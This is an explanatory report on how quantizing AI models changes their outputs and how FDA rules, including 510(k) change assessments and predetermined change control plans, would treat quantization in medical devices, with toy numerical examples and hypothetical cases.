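# Re-checking AI models after quantization: what the FDA's predetermined change control plans suggest

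## What quantization does and how medical devices reach the market

Quantization makes a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model smaller and cheaper to run by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that the model combines with its input, layer after layer, to produce an output. Developers usually store each weight in 16 or 32 bits, and a model in that form is called the full-precision model. Quantization to 8 or 4 bits replaces each weight with the nearest value on a much shorter list. The quantized model is a close copy of the original but gives different answers on some inputs.

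The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. Since 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to authorize certain future changes to a device in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which describes each change and how the manufacturer will assess it. Quantizing the model inside a device could be one such change. Whether a PCCP would catch the harm that quantization can do, and whether regulators could use the same arrangement for AI outside medicine, depends on how quantization works and how devices reach the market.

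### Rounding a weight

Four bits can distinguish 16 values and eight bits can distinguish 256, so the designer of a quantization scheme has to choose where on the number line to put them. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*, set out the symmetric scheme that engineers commonly use for weights. Take the largest weight in absolute value, α, and divide it by the largest integer the format can hold, q_max. The quotient is the step size, s = α / q_max. Then divide each weight x by s, round to the nearest whole number and store that whole number. When the model runs, multiplying by s again recovers an approximate weight:

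x̂ = s × round(x / s)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.7 and another weight is 0.34. Signed 4-bit integers run from −8 to 7 and signed 8-bit integers from −128 to 127, which gives these results:

| Format | Largest integer | Step size | Stored integer for 0.34 | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 7 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.04 |
| 8-bit | 127 | about 0.0055 | 62 | about 0.342 | about 0.002 |

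The 4-bit error is about 12% of the weight, and the 8-bit error is about 0.5%. The error never exceeds half a step, but a single outlier can make the step much larger. If the group also contained a weight of 7.0, the 4-bit step would grow to 1.0 and the weight of 0.34 would be rounded to zero. Engineers therefore often compute a separate step size for each channel or small group of weights. They can also choose a floating-point format, whose values lie closer together near zero. Because of these choices, two models labeled "4-bit" may differ a good deal in what they compute, so Song and colleagues ask researchers to report the full configuration along with the bit count.

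Quantization reduces the memory a model needs. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. At 4 bits it takes 35 GB, plus a little for the step sizes. An accelerator card with 80 GB of memory can hold the 4-bit version but not the original. Song and colleagues point out that any speed-up depends on whether the hardware and its software can calculate directly in the smaller format.

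### Which numbers, and at what stage

Weight quantization, as in the example, changes only the weights. Engineers can also quantize activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model processes an input. According to *PhaseQuant* (2026), activations are harder to quantize because they change with every input, whereas weights stay fixed once training ends. In language models, a few tokens (words or parts of words) produce extremely large activations, which increase the step size just as the weight of 7.0 did above.

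Quantization can also shrink the key-value cache. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in this cache to avoid computing them again. The cache grows with the length of the text. *RTP-LLM* (2026), which describes Alibaba's software for serving its language models, calls the cache a bottleneck for models that accept 128,000 tokens or more and reports that 8-bit storage halves its size. In specialists' shorthand, W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W4A4KV4 means 4-bit weights, activations and key-value cache.

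Post-training quantization converts a finished model, typically without further training. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training. The forward computation uses rounded weights while the training software adjusts full-precision copies, so the model adapts to the rounding. In Song and colleagues' survey, 8-bit versions of this method are close to lossless on standard image and text tasks, but the losses become sharp below 3 bits. The method also requires an expensive training run. According to *Systematic Characterization of LLM Quantization* (2025), that expense is why post-training quantization dominates for large language models. Because post-training quantization typically needs no further training, a company or hospital that holds a copy of the weights can quantize a model it did not train.

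Post-training methods often need calibration data, a small sample of inputs that engineers run through the model to see what range its activations occupy. Any later values outside the chosen range are cut off at its edge. *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used only 128 text samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Encyclopedia text contains few radiology reports and few requests for help with a crime, so a model calibrated on it gets little tuning for the inputs where an error would matter most. Wee and colleagues see the procedure's goal as the main fault. The usual methods minimize the numerical difference between the outputs of the full-precision and quantized models, so the loss of a refusal counts no more than any other difference of the same size. Their method changes this goal but keeps the ordinary calibration text.

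Quantization is one form of compression, which means any change that makes a trained model smaller or reduces the computation it needs to run. Pruning, another form, removes weights or whole blocks of the network and leaves the remaining weights at their original precision. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the original's outputs. A quantized model keeps the original's architecture and has a counterpart for each of its weights, whereas a distilled model does neither and is arguably a new model that behaves similarly.

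### Why a small error can change an answer

Rounding errors matter most when a model's score is close to its decision threshold. A very simple device might take two measurements from a scan, a and b, and flag the scan when 0.34a + 0.7b exceeds 0.5. At full precision, a scan with a = 1 and b = 0.25 scores 0.515, so the device flags it. With 4-bit weights the score drops to 0.475 and the device doesn't flag it. With 8-bit weights the score is about 0.517 and the device flags it, as it does at full precision. If b is 0.9 instead, the score is 0.97 before 4-bit rounding and 0.93 after it, so the device flags the scan either way.

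A flip is a case on which the quantized and full-precision models give different answers, regardless of which is right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains flips in language models much as the toy device example does. On a multiple-choice question, the margin is the gap in probability between the model's best and second-best options. Quantization adds noise to those probabilities, and when the margin is narrow, a little noise is enough to swap the two options. Correct answers tend to have wider margins than wrong ones, so they change less often. This is one reason a model's accuracy can stay almost the same while a fair number of its answers change. Many of the changes are to answers that were already wrong, and some of the rest cancel out.

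More recent measurements support this account, with an important exception. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a decision model, Clef-flash, with the original. The original gave its preferred option a probability below 70% on 16.3% of the questions, and these questions accounted for all the flips of one 8-bit version and 86% of the flips of one 4-bit version. Yet that 4-bit version also flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original had been at least 90% confident, and the same 4-bit format flipped 28 of 19,233 such questions in a larger model. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), a study of models converted to run on phones and similar hardware, found that the margin predicted flips well where the 8-bit conversion had preserved accuracy, but not where the conversion had gone wrong. A tester who checks only close calls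 will therefore find most flips in a sound conversion but miss the rare flips on questions the original answered confidently, which may be the ones a doctor is least inclined to question.

### When software is a medical device

Under US law, the FDA's authority over a product depends on what the product is for, whatever technology it uses. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, reproduced in the FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*, defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended, among other things, to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Software can be a device on its own, such as a program that reads chest X-rays on an ordinary hospital computer, or part of a physical device, such as the code in a pacemaker.

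The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. These include software for hospital administration, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease, and for keeping patient records. Some software that advises clinicians is also exempt if it meets certain conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

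Much then depends on intended use, the general purpose of the product. The FDA's *Step 1*, the opening page of an online questionnaire for software makers, defines it as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the product's labeling. Their statements about the product, its design, or the circumstances in which they distribute it can show that intent. Intended use includes the narrower indications for use, which name the disease or condition and the patients concerned.

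The same model weights can therefore be part of a regulated device in one product and fall outside the FDA's authority in another. A company that sells a language model to diagnose pneumonia is selling a device. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in September 2026 that general-purpose chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's authority, even though many people consult them about their health. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added a feature to an over-the-counter glucose sensor that uses generative AI to write personalized wellness recommendations. Dexcom said the feature needed no submission to the FDA, even though the sensor is a medical product.

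### The three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what a manufacturer must do before selling one. Most devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, and some in Class II need no review before sale. For the rest, the manufacturer applies for permission to sell by filing a marketing submission through one of three main routes.

Most moderate-risk devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Act. The manufacturer must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technological characteristics and performance to one already legally on the market. For example, the manufacturer of a new program for spotting lung nodules would typically compare it to an older one. If a low- or moderate-risk device has no suitable predecessor, the manufacturer can request a De Novo classification. High-risk devices,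 in Class III, generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route, which requires the manufacturer to develop clinical evidence about the device itself.

Most AI-enabled devices have come through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service, and radiology, cardiology and neurology account for the majority. By September 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. Its experience therefore comes from products that mostly do a narrow job, such as marking a suspected bleed on a scan, and includes little about how a chatbot behaves under hostile questioning. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative devices. Its discussion paper describes a possible assessment, loosely modelled on the training of physicians, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation.

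A few products can now reach patients without any of the three routes. Under the TEMPO pilot, the FDA does not intend to enforce premarket authorization requirements for selected digital devices used in a Medicare and Medicaid payment model for chronic disease. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) names a Dexcom glucose program as the first selected. The agency has not yet evaluated the selected devices' effectiveness for their uses in the pilot, and the manufacturers must collect and report real-world data on them.

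Outside the pilot, the FDA authorizes a device based on evidence for the version it reviewed, and a later change may require a new submission.

### What the tests measure

Studies of diagnostic devices often report sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the device correctly flags. If 100 patients in a study have pneumonia and the device flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the device correctly clears. If another 900 patients do not have pneumonia and the device clears 810, its specificity is also 90%. But it has also wrongly flagged 90 patients, as many as it correctly flagged, so neither figure means much unless the reader knows how common the disease is. Changing the threshold for flagging a scan improves one figure at the expense of the other. A lower threshold catches more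 disease but also flags more healthy people. A rounding error that lowers scores, as in the toy device above, acts like a higher threshold.

Clinical performance is how well a device does its medical task in the patients its maker intends it for. An X-ray program might reach 90% sensitivity in adults and 75% in children. If its indications cover only adults, the adult figure describes its clinical performance. If they also cover children, an average over a mostly adult sample would hide the lower sensitivity in children.

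A model is behaviourally safe if it avoids harmful conduct across the inputs it may receive, including hostile ones and ones outside its purpose. For example, a patient might ask an assistant built to explain discharge instructions how many painkillers would be fatal. A safe assistant declines to give the number and directs the patient to help. Developers train a language model to respond this way after it has learned to predict text. Wee and colleagues warn that a quantized model can lose some of these safe responses even if it still predicts text well. Testers can't measure this kind of conduct by counting sick and healthy patients, so they have to write or collect the requests themselves, and the score depends on which requests they include.

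## When a software change needs a new FDA review

A manufacturer that changes the software in an authorized device needs a new marketing submission only when the change is significant. The manufacturer first decides whether it is, and may do so without consulting the FDA.

### What makes a change significant

For devices on the 510(k) route, a manufacturer must file a new 510(k) when it is about to sell a device "significantly changed or modified in design, components, method of manufacture, or intended use." This covers any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device," and any major change in intended use. The rule is in section 807.81(a)(3) of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FDA reproduces in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017).

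Quantization normally doesn't change a device's intended use, since a program meant to detect pneumonia still has that purpose afterwards, so the dispute will be about safety and effectiveness. The word "could" means that a manufacturer has to consider possible effects as well as known ones. Improvements count too, so a change that makes a device much more sensitive also needs a new 510(k). The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes disagree about what "significant" means.

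Section 814.39(a) covers high-risk devices with premarket approval (PMA). The manufacturer must file a PMA supplement and wait for approval before making a change that affects the device's safety or effectiveness. The rule doesn't say "significantly", so even a small effect should be enough to require a supplement. Section 814.39(b), which the agency revised in *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024), lets the manufacturer skip the supplement if the change has no such effect and the manufacturer includes it in its periodic reports to the FDA.

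If quantization reverses the result on a few borderline scans, the maker of a 510(k) device could argue that the effect is too small to be significant. The maker of a PMA device would have to argue that there is no effect on safety or effectiveness at all, which is much harder once the reversals are documented.

### The FDA's decision steps

The October 2017 guidance explains how manufacturers should decide whether a software change needs a new FDA review, for 510(k) devices and most devices classified through De Novo. It isn't legally binding, but the FDA still lists it as final.

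If a manufacturer is changing its software to significantly improve clinical results or to reduce a known risk, it probably needs a new 510(k). Otherwise, it works through the questions below, in which "new 510(k)" means that the FDA thinks a submission is likely to be necessary.

| Question | If the answer is yes | FDA's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? | Document it | A patch that removes a security flaw |
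| 2. Does it only return the device to the specification the FDA cleared? | Document it | A fix for software that cut some specimen barcodes short |
| 3a. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control? | New 510(k) | A brain-activity monitor that calculates an additional measure, which could mislead a doctor if it is wrong |
| 3b. Does it create, require or alter a safeguard against serious harm? | New 510(k) | A surgical robot whose instrument may now move further before a fault stops it |
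| 4. Could it significantly affect clinical function, or performance specifications tied to the intended use? | New 510(k) | A laboratory analyzer that works 20% faster because it incubates samples for less time |

Serious harm here means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional treatment. Risk usually combines the severity of harm with its probability, but the FDA notes that software failures are systematic, so ordinary statistics can't predict how often they will occur. A manufacturer that can't estimate the probability of harm should go by severity alone. Rounding errors are systematic in this way, because the same weights and scan will normally produce the same wrong answer every time.

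The guidance compares the analyzer in the last row with a second analyzer that runs 5% faster because it moves samples into position more quickly. The second manufacturer only has to document the change. How each analyzer saves time matters more than the percentage. Shorter incubation alters the chemical reaction that produces the result, whereas faster delivery does not. Quantization is closer to shorter incubation because it gains speed by altering the calculation that produces the diagnosis.

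A manufacturer that answers "no" to every question still has to consider several kinds of change that the FDA treats as gray areas. "Infrastructure" changes affect supporting software, such as compilers, drivers and libraries. "Architecture" changes include adapting the software to a new hardware platform. "Core algorithm" changes affect the calculation that the intended use depends on. These labels alone do not determine whether a change needs a new review, and the agency encourages manufacturers to ask its reviewers when in doubt.

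For each change, the manufacturer compares the changed device with the version the FDA last cleared. A company that reduced a cleared 32-bit model to 16 bits, then 8, then 4 would have to compare the 4-bit model with the 32-bit one, even if each step looked harmless.

### Documenting a change without FDA review

When a manufacturer of a 510(k) device concludes that a software change needs no new submission, it records its reasoning, keeps the record on file and releases the new version. The FDA may learn of the change from an inspection or a later 510(k), though the later 510(k) may not mention it. The FDA expects that submission to describe earlier minor changes only in as much detail as the original did, and gives the version of a printer driver as an example of something it would not expect to see. If the original submission did not state the model's numerical precision, a manufacturer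 might reasonably leave out a change in precision.

The record is part of the manufacturer's quality system, the set of procedures a company uses to control how it designs and makes its devices. A new rule for these systems took effect on February 2, 2026. It adopts an international standard, ISO 13485:2016, and its requirements are substantially similar to the old ones, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). Greenlight Guru's *Definitive Guide to Change Management & Change Control for Medical Devices* places design changes under clause 7.3.9 of that standard. According to a checklist from ComplianceQuest, which like Greenlight Guru sells quality-management software, the manufacturer must determine how much a change matters for the device's function, performance, usability, safety, intended use and regulatory obligations.

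Under the old rule, the FDA also required manufacturers to verify that the software met its specification and validate that the device met its users' needs, whether or not they filed a submission. A company that quantizes the model in its device therefore already has to check the result. But if it classes the change as minor, it chooses the tests and pass marks itself, and no FDA reviewer sees them before patients are exposed to the new version.

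Inspectors can review a software change after the manufacturer has decided that it doesn't need a new 510(k). FDA training slides list product and process changes among the items an inspector must cover in a baseline inspection. Under the new rule, inspectors may also read internal and supplier audits, which they could not read under the old rule. If the change did need a new 510(k), the manufacturer had no legal right to sell the changed device before clearance.

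### Five hard cases

The FDA's 2017 guidance doesn't mention quantization, compression or machine learning. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) and Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) summarize the agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices. Both law firms' summaries list changes to models, prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails, but neither mentions quantization. The FDA may still have addressed it in individual cases, either in the public summaries of authorized AI devices or in correspondence with their manufacturers. The answers below are inferences from the 2017 guidance, not FDA positions.

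Suppose a manufacturer converts an X-ray program from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and runs it on the same hospital computer. The change does not address cybersecurity or restore a specification. The manufacturer's list of risks presumably already includes a missed pneumonia, with a radiologist's own reading of the scan as a safeguard, so whether the change needs a new review depends on question 4.

The answer depends partly on which 16-bit format the manufacturer uses. Rounding a weight to the common half-precision format changes it by at most about 0.05%. In bfloat16, which covers a wider range of values with fewer digits, the limit is about 0.4%. The toy device in the previous section flagged scans scoring above 0.5. For a scan close to that threshold, rounding the two weights would move the score by no more than about 0.00025 in half precision or 0.002 in bfloat16. A real network has many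 layers where these errors can add up or cancel out, so the manufacturer has to measure the total effect.

The manufacturer would need to run the original and half-precision versions on the same scans, compare their scores, count the diagnoses that change, and look closely at cases near the decision threshold. It should also check that no intermediate value exceeds 65,504, the largest number half precision can hold. If the scores barely move and no diagnosis changes, documenting the change without seeking a new FDA review looks defensible.

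If the manufacturer wants to run the program inside a new portable scanner whose chip calculates in 8-bit integers, the number format and the hardware change at once, and the look of the images probably does too. The FDA tells manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together. It gives support for a new hardware platform as an example of an architecture change in software, and covers the scanner itself in companion guidance on non-software changes. If either guidance points to a new 510(k), the manufacturer probably has to file one.

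The software decision again depends on question 4, but it requires broader evidence. The manufacturer should test the converted model on the chip itself, because a desktop simulation may round differently. The test needs images from the new scanner, since a calibration range chosen for the old scanner's images could cut off values in the new ones. The manufacturer also needs to measure sensitivity and specificity for each patient group in the device's indications. Running the full-precision model on the same images would show whether any loss came from the rounding or from the scanner. Even if 8-bit conversion usually preserves accuracy, combining it with a new scanner makes a new 510(k) likely.

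**Four-bit weights in a patient-facing chatbot.** Regulated chatbots for patients are rare, if they exist at all. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, describes an apparent example called UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc combines a fixed protocol with a language model that converses with patients, under a clinician's supervision.

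Suppose the FDA has cleared a chatbot that advises patients about symptoms, and its manufacturer now wants to store the weights in 4 bits. Question 4 applies to the quality of the advice, but questions 3a and 3b matter more. The chatbot has been trained to decline dangerous requests and send people with chest pain to an emergency department. These habits are safeguards against serious harm, and rounding the weights could affect them because they are stored in those weights.

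In the FDA's surgical robot examples, a manufacturer that lets the instrument move further before a fault stops it needs a new 510(k), while one that calculates the movement more accurately and keeps the original limit can answer "no" to question 3b. By analogy, to answer "no", the chatbot's manufacturer would need a written limit, such as the share of emergencies the chatbot must recognize, and proof that the 4-bit version still meets it. A company that never listed refusals among its safeguards has no such limit for them, and might answer "no" only because refusals aren't in its risk file.

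The evidence would have to include tests with harmful requests, disguised emergencies, hostile prompts and long conversations, each run several times because a chatbot's answers can vary. It would also have to include tests with harmless questions, to detect over-refusal. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper proposes testing whether a device stays within its scope under adversarial prompting, and counts over-refusal as a failure. A separate filter that the manufacturer leaves at full precision could count as an existing safeguard, but only against the requests it catches. Since the possible harm includes death and the safeguard itself has changed, the safer reading seems to be that the change needs a new 510(k).

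An engineer can quantize the chatbot's key-value cache to 8 bits by changing one line in the serving software's configuration, without changing the weights. The difficulty is getting anyone to ask the FDA's questions about such a change. The FDA counts patches and "tweaks" as design changes whatever a company calls them, and it defines software as the instructions that control a device's actions or output. On that reading, a setting that can alter the chatbot's answers is part of the device. Changing it most resembles an infrastructure change, so questions 3 and 4 apply as they do to the 4-bit weights.

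A procedure that tracks only the model file would miss a change to the cache format. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that under the current quality rule, verification after release is triggered by design changes. If the manufacturer doesn't recognize the cache setting as a design change, it doesn't have to run the tests. It would need to record the cache format as part of the device's configuration and test the device with the setting on. Those tests should include the longest conversations the product allows, because the cache grows with the text and short questions would hardly use it.

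The guidance gives its clearest answer for distillation into a smaller model. The FDA warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims and risks stay the same, because it may affect performance indirectly. A distilled model has newly trained weights and often a different architecture, so it closely resembles a rewrite. Under question 4, the manufacturer would need much the same evidence as for a new model: clinical validation on patients whose data was not used to train either version, with results for each relevant group. Agreement with the original model would not be enough, since the smaller model may reproduce the original's mistakes.

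### The circularity problem

The first four cases share a difficulty that comes from the order of the FDA's steps. The manufacturer first assesses, based on risk, whether the change could significantly affect the device. If it concludes that the change could not, it runs routine tests to confirm this. After any unexpected result, it goes through the questions again and may find that the change needs a new 510(k). If it concludes that the change could significantly affect the device, the FDA requires a new 510(k) even when every test goes well.

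A manufacturer can assess a change first and then use tests to confirm the assessment when an engineer can foresee the change's effect. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer enlarges the text on a sterilizer's display, and an engineer can tell without an experiment that the sterilizer will work as before. The effect of quantization is hard to predict from the number of bits alone, because two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave differently. The manufacturer has to quantize the model and test it to find out whether quantization could significantly affect the device, so the assessment ends up based on the tests that were supposed to confirm it.

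A strict reading of "could" avoids the circularity, but it would require a new 510(k) for every quantization, because any rounding might reverse a diagnosis somewhere. Even the 16-bit conversion that changed no diagnosis would need one, and both the manufacturer and the FDA would spend time on a submission with little to review.

On a lenient reading, the manufacturer can test first and, if it finds nothing wrong, record that the change could not have had a significant effect. This is defensible, because a judgment about what a change could do needs evidence, and a measurement is better than a guess. But the manufacturer's choice of test then determines whether the FDA reviews the change. For example, a test set might include 100 patients with pneumonia, of whom the full-precision program detects 90. The quantized version might miss four of those 90 but detect four of the ten that the original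 missed. Sensitivity is 90% both times, so a tester who compares only that figure would not notice that the results for eight of the 100 patients had flipped. The 2017 guidance gives no figure for how many flips, or how large a loss of sensitivity, would be significant.

Manufacturers could limit this freedom by writing down their tests and pass marks before they quantize anything. In a PCCP, they do this with the FDA's agreement, but they must still judge whether a change is significant. In a webinar on *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA staff said that a plan should contain only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and that a manufacturer must assess any change outside the plan under the ordinary rules. A company that classes quantization as minor therefore has no reason to put it in a plan, so the FDA has no reason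 to examine its tests in advance.

The agency is considering other arrangements for generative devices. Arnold & Porter report that the options in the August 2026 paper range from documentation in the quality system to FDA authorization before each change. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy. Hall Render describe one of its ideas, re-benchmarking, in which the manufacturer would repeat the tests from the original authorization after a change to the model or its guardrails and use the results to judge whether safety or effectiveness had suffered. Under this approach, a manufacturer that quantized a model would test it before judging whether the change was significant, using tests it had not chosen for that change.

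## What a predetermined change control plan contains

In a PCCP, a manufacturer and the FDA agree in advance on a change, its tests and its pass marks. The manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can later release each listed change that passes its tests, without another marketing submission.

### From discussion paper to law

The FDA first described such plans in April 2019, in a discussion paper on devices that use machine learning. Manufacturers of these devices often want to retrain their models as new data arrives, but the ordinary rules require a separate submission for each significant update.

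Congress gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis on December 29, 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA explains that, under this section, a manufacturer doesn't need a new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that is consistent with an authorized plan. The change must keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must stay substantially equivalent to the older device it was compared with. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and may require the manufacturer to notify it if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. Section 515C applies to all devices, with or without AI. FDA staff describe it as "self-executing," so manufacturers can submit a plan without waiting for guidance.

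The FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in April 2023 and the final version on December 4, 2024. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found few differences between the two versions and considered the new title the most noteworthy, because it extended the guidance from machine learning to AI in general.

The agency reissued the guidance on August 18, 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA Group (2025), a private consultancy, reports in its newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* that the agency removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The December 2024 text had cited the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from which it borrowed a list of patient characteristics, such as disability and national origin, for manufacturers to consider when collecting data. The FDA had also aligned its definitions of AI and machine learning with President Biden's 2023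 executive order on AI.

The August 2025 version of the guidance appears to keep the same scheme. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that it still has a decision flowchart and example scenarios, and the FDA's summary of it lists the same three parts of a plan. The December 2024 text is therefore still a good guide to what the agency expects.

### The three parts

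Suppose the FDA is reviewing a program that detects pneumonia in X-rays. The program runs at full precision, and the manufacturer expects to release an 8-bit version later. The manufacturer's change control plan would have three parts.

The first, the Description of Modifications, lists the changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each with a reason and a statement of how the changed device should perform. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will make each change, and whether every hospital will receive the same version. For the X-ray program, "optimize the model" would be too vague an entry. A useful one would name the 8-bit format, the conversion software and the chip, and state whether the manufacturer will quantize activations as well as weights.

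The second part, the Modification Protocol, describes how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It includes the acceptance criteria, which are pass marks set before testing.

In the third part, the Impact Assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests will control the risks. An 8-bit X-ray program might run on cheaper hardware but miss more cases of pneumonia, perhaps mainly in one group of patients. The FDA also asks how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. If the same plan allows re-training, for example, the manufacturer has to consider that re-training alters the weights and activations, so step sizes chosen for the old model may not suit the new one.

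The FDA suggests a table with a row for each change and a column for each component of the protocol, so that a reviewer can find the test that supports a given change.

### What the protocol must cover

The FDA divides the Modification Protocol into four components. Its guidance covers devices in general, so the last column below shows how each component would apply to the hypothetical X-ray program.

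| Component | What the manufacturer describes | Application to the 8-bit X-ray program |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect and label data, and keep test data away from the developers | Calibration images that are separate from the test images |
| Re-training | Which parts of the model will change, by what method, and what will prompt the change | Whether quantization takes place during training or afterwards, and with what settings |
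| Performance evaluation | Study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria | Minimum sensitivity and specificity, measured on the chip that hospitals will use |
| Update procedures | How it will release the change, inform users, revise the labeling and monitor the device | Release notes that give the new format and its measured performance |

An appendix expands these components into 83 numbered questions, only seven of which are about re-training. Many of the others would apply to quantization with little change.

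Several of the data questions are about whether the test is independent. The FDA defines test data as data never used to train the model, and says it should generally come from different sites than the training data. The FDA also asks what will stop developers from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly. This is a practical concern with quantization because engineers can quickly produce many versions of a model. If they try 20 combinations of settings and keep the one that scores best on the test images, its score will probably overstate how well the model does on new patients.

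The manufacturer also has to explain its reference standard, the best available way to establish each patient's true condition. For chest X-rays, this might be the agreed reading of several radiologists. Without a reference standard, a tester could count the flips between the full-precision and 8-bit programs but couldn't tell which flips were errors.

For performance evaluation, the FDA asks how the manufacturer will make sure a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, doesn't come with an unacceptable loss in another, such as specificity. It also asks which high-risk groups of patients and which unusually difficult cases the manufacturer will test, and whether stored data is enough or people need to try the device.

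Some of the FDA's questions on updates concern what happens after release, including how the manufacturer will track adverse events for each version and whether it can restore an earlier one. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer will run data from past patients through the updated model, and whether it plans to tell anyone if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. A manufacturer that reran this data after quantization would be checking for flips among real patients. However, the FDA presents all these as questions to consider, so it can authorize a plan without such a check if the reviewers accept the rest.

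### Two comparisons for every change

The FDA recommends that manufacturers compare each newly changed device with both the original device and the last modified version. Each comparison can reveal a loss that the other would miss.

Suppose the X-ray program starts with a sensitivity of 90% and the plan allows a loss of up to two percentage points. The manufacturer re-trains the model, then converts it to 8 bits, then to 4 bits, and each step lowers sensitivity by 1.5 points. Every change passes if each version is compared with the one before it, but the 8-bit version fails if it is compared with the original, because sensitivity has fallen by three points to 87%.

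Suppose instead that re-training raises sensitivity to 94% and the 8-bit version lowers it to 89%. The 8-bit version passes a comparison with the original because it is only one point lower. But it is five points lower than the program hospitals are using, and a comparison with the last version shows this.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples includes a limit of this kind. The device is software that monitors the vital signs of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to re-train the model to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. This margin is the largest loss of sensitivity that the plan allows. The re-trained model meets both conditions, so the manufacturer can release it without a new submission.

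In this example, the FDA uses letters in place of numbers for the baseline and the margin, but it says that a finished plan should contain specific criteria whenever possible. It gives no general figure for how much sensitivity a device may lose. Each manufacturer proposes its own figure, explains its clinical reasoning, and negotiates the figure with the reviewers.

The tests must also cover performance that the change might affect unintentionally. For software that controls hardware, this includes how the hardware behaves after the change.

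### Releasing a change, or withholding it

When a change is ready, the manufacturer asks whether the plan lists it and whether the work followed the protocol. The FDA's flowchart leads to these results:

| Situation | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The plan lists the change, and the manufacturer followed the protocol and met the criteria | The manufacturer documents the change and releases it without a new submission |
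| The plan lists the change, but the manufacturer departed from the protocol or missed a criterion | The manufacturer cannot use the plan and will probably need a new submission |
| The plan doesn't list the change | The manufacturer applies the ordinary test of significance |

The protocol should state that if a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer will record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, which might include a corrupted batch of test images.

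A company has to follow the method in its plan, even if a different one works well. In another of the FDA's examples, a company makes software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan allows it to re-train the model for patients with a particular condition. The company does so, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, and the FDA concludes that the company needs a new submission. By the same reasoning, a company whose plan names one quantization tool could not switch to another without a new submission, even if the second tool produced an equally accurate model.

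The FDA says that deviating from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded," two legal categories of product that federal law bars from interstate commerce. The agency can respond by, for example, seizing the devices or seeking a court injunction. A manufacturer that records a failed test and withholds the change is following its protocol, so these penalties presumably apply only if it releases the change anyway. Abandoning a planned change, or filing an ordinary submission for it, is not a deviation either.

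The manufacturer's next submission should summarize the changes it has released under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether those changes were adequate. A competitor that wants to show its own product is substantially equivalent to the device must compare it with the version from before the planned changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version in a new 510(k). This guards against gradual decline across the market. A competitor of the X-ray program, for example, would have to match the full-precision model, not the 8-bit one.

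### Where quantization fits

The FDA names three types of change that may suit a plan:

- changes to measured performance, such as better accuracy after re-training on new data from the same kind of patients;
- changes to the device's inputs or compatibility, such as images from another make of scanner, "different compatible hardware" or a new operating system;
- some changes to how and for whom the device is used, such as re-training that supports its use in a particular group of patients already covered by its indications.

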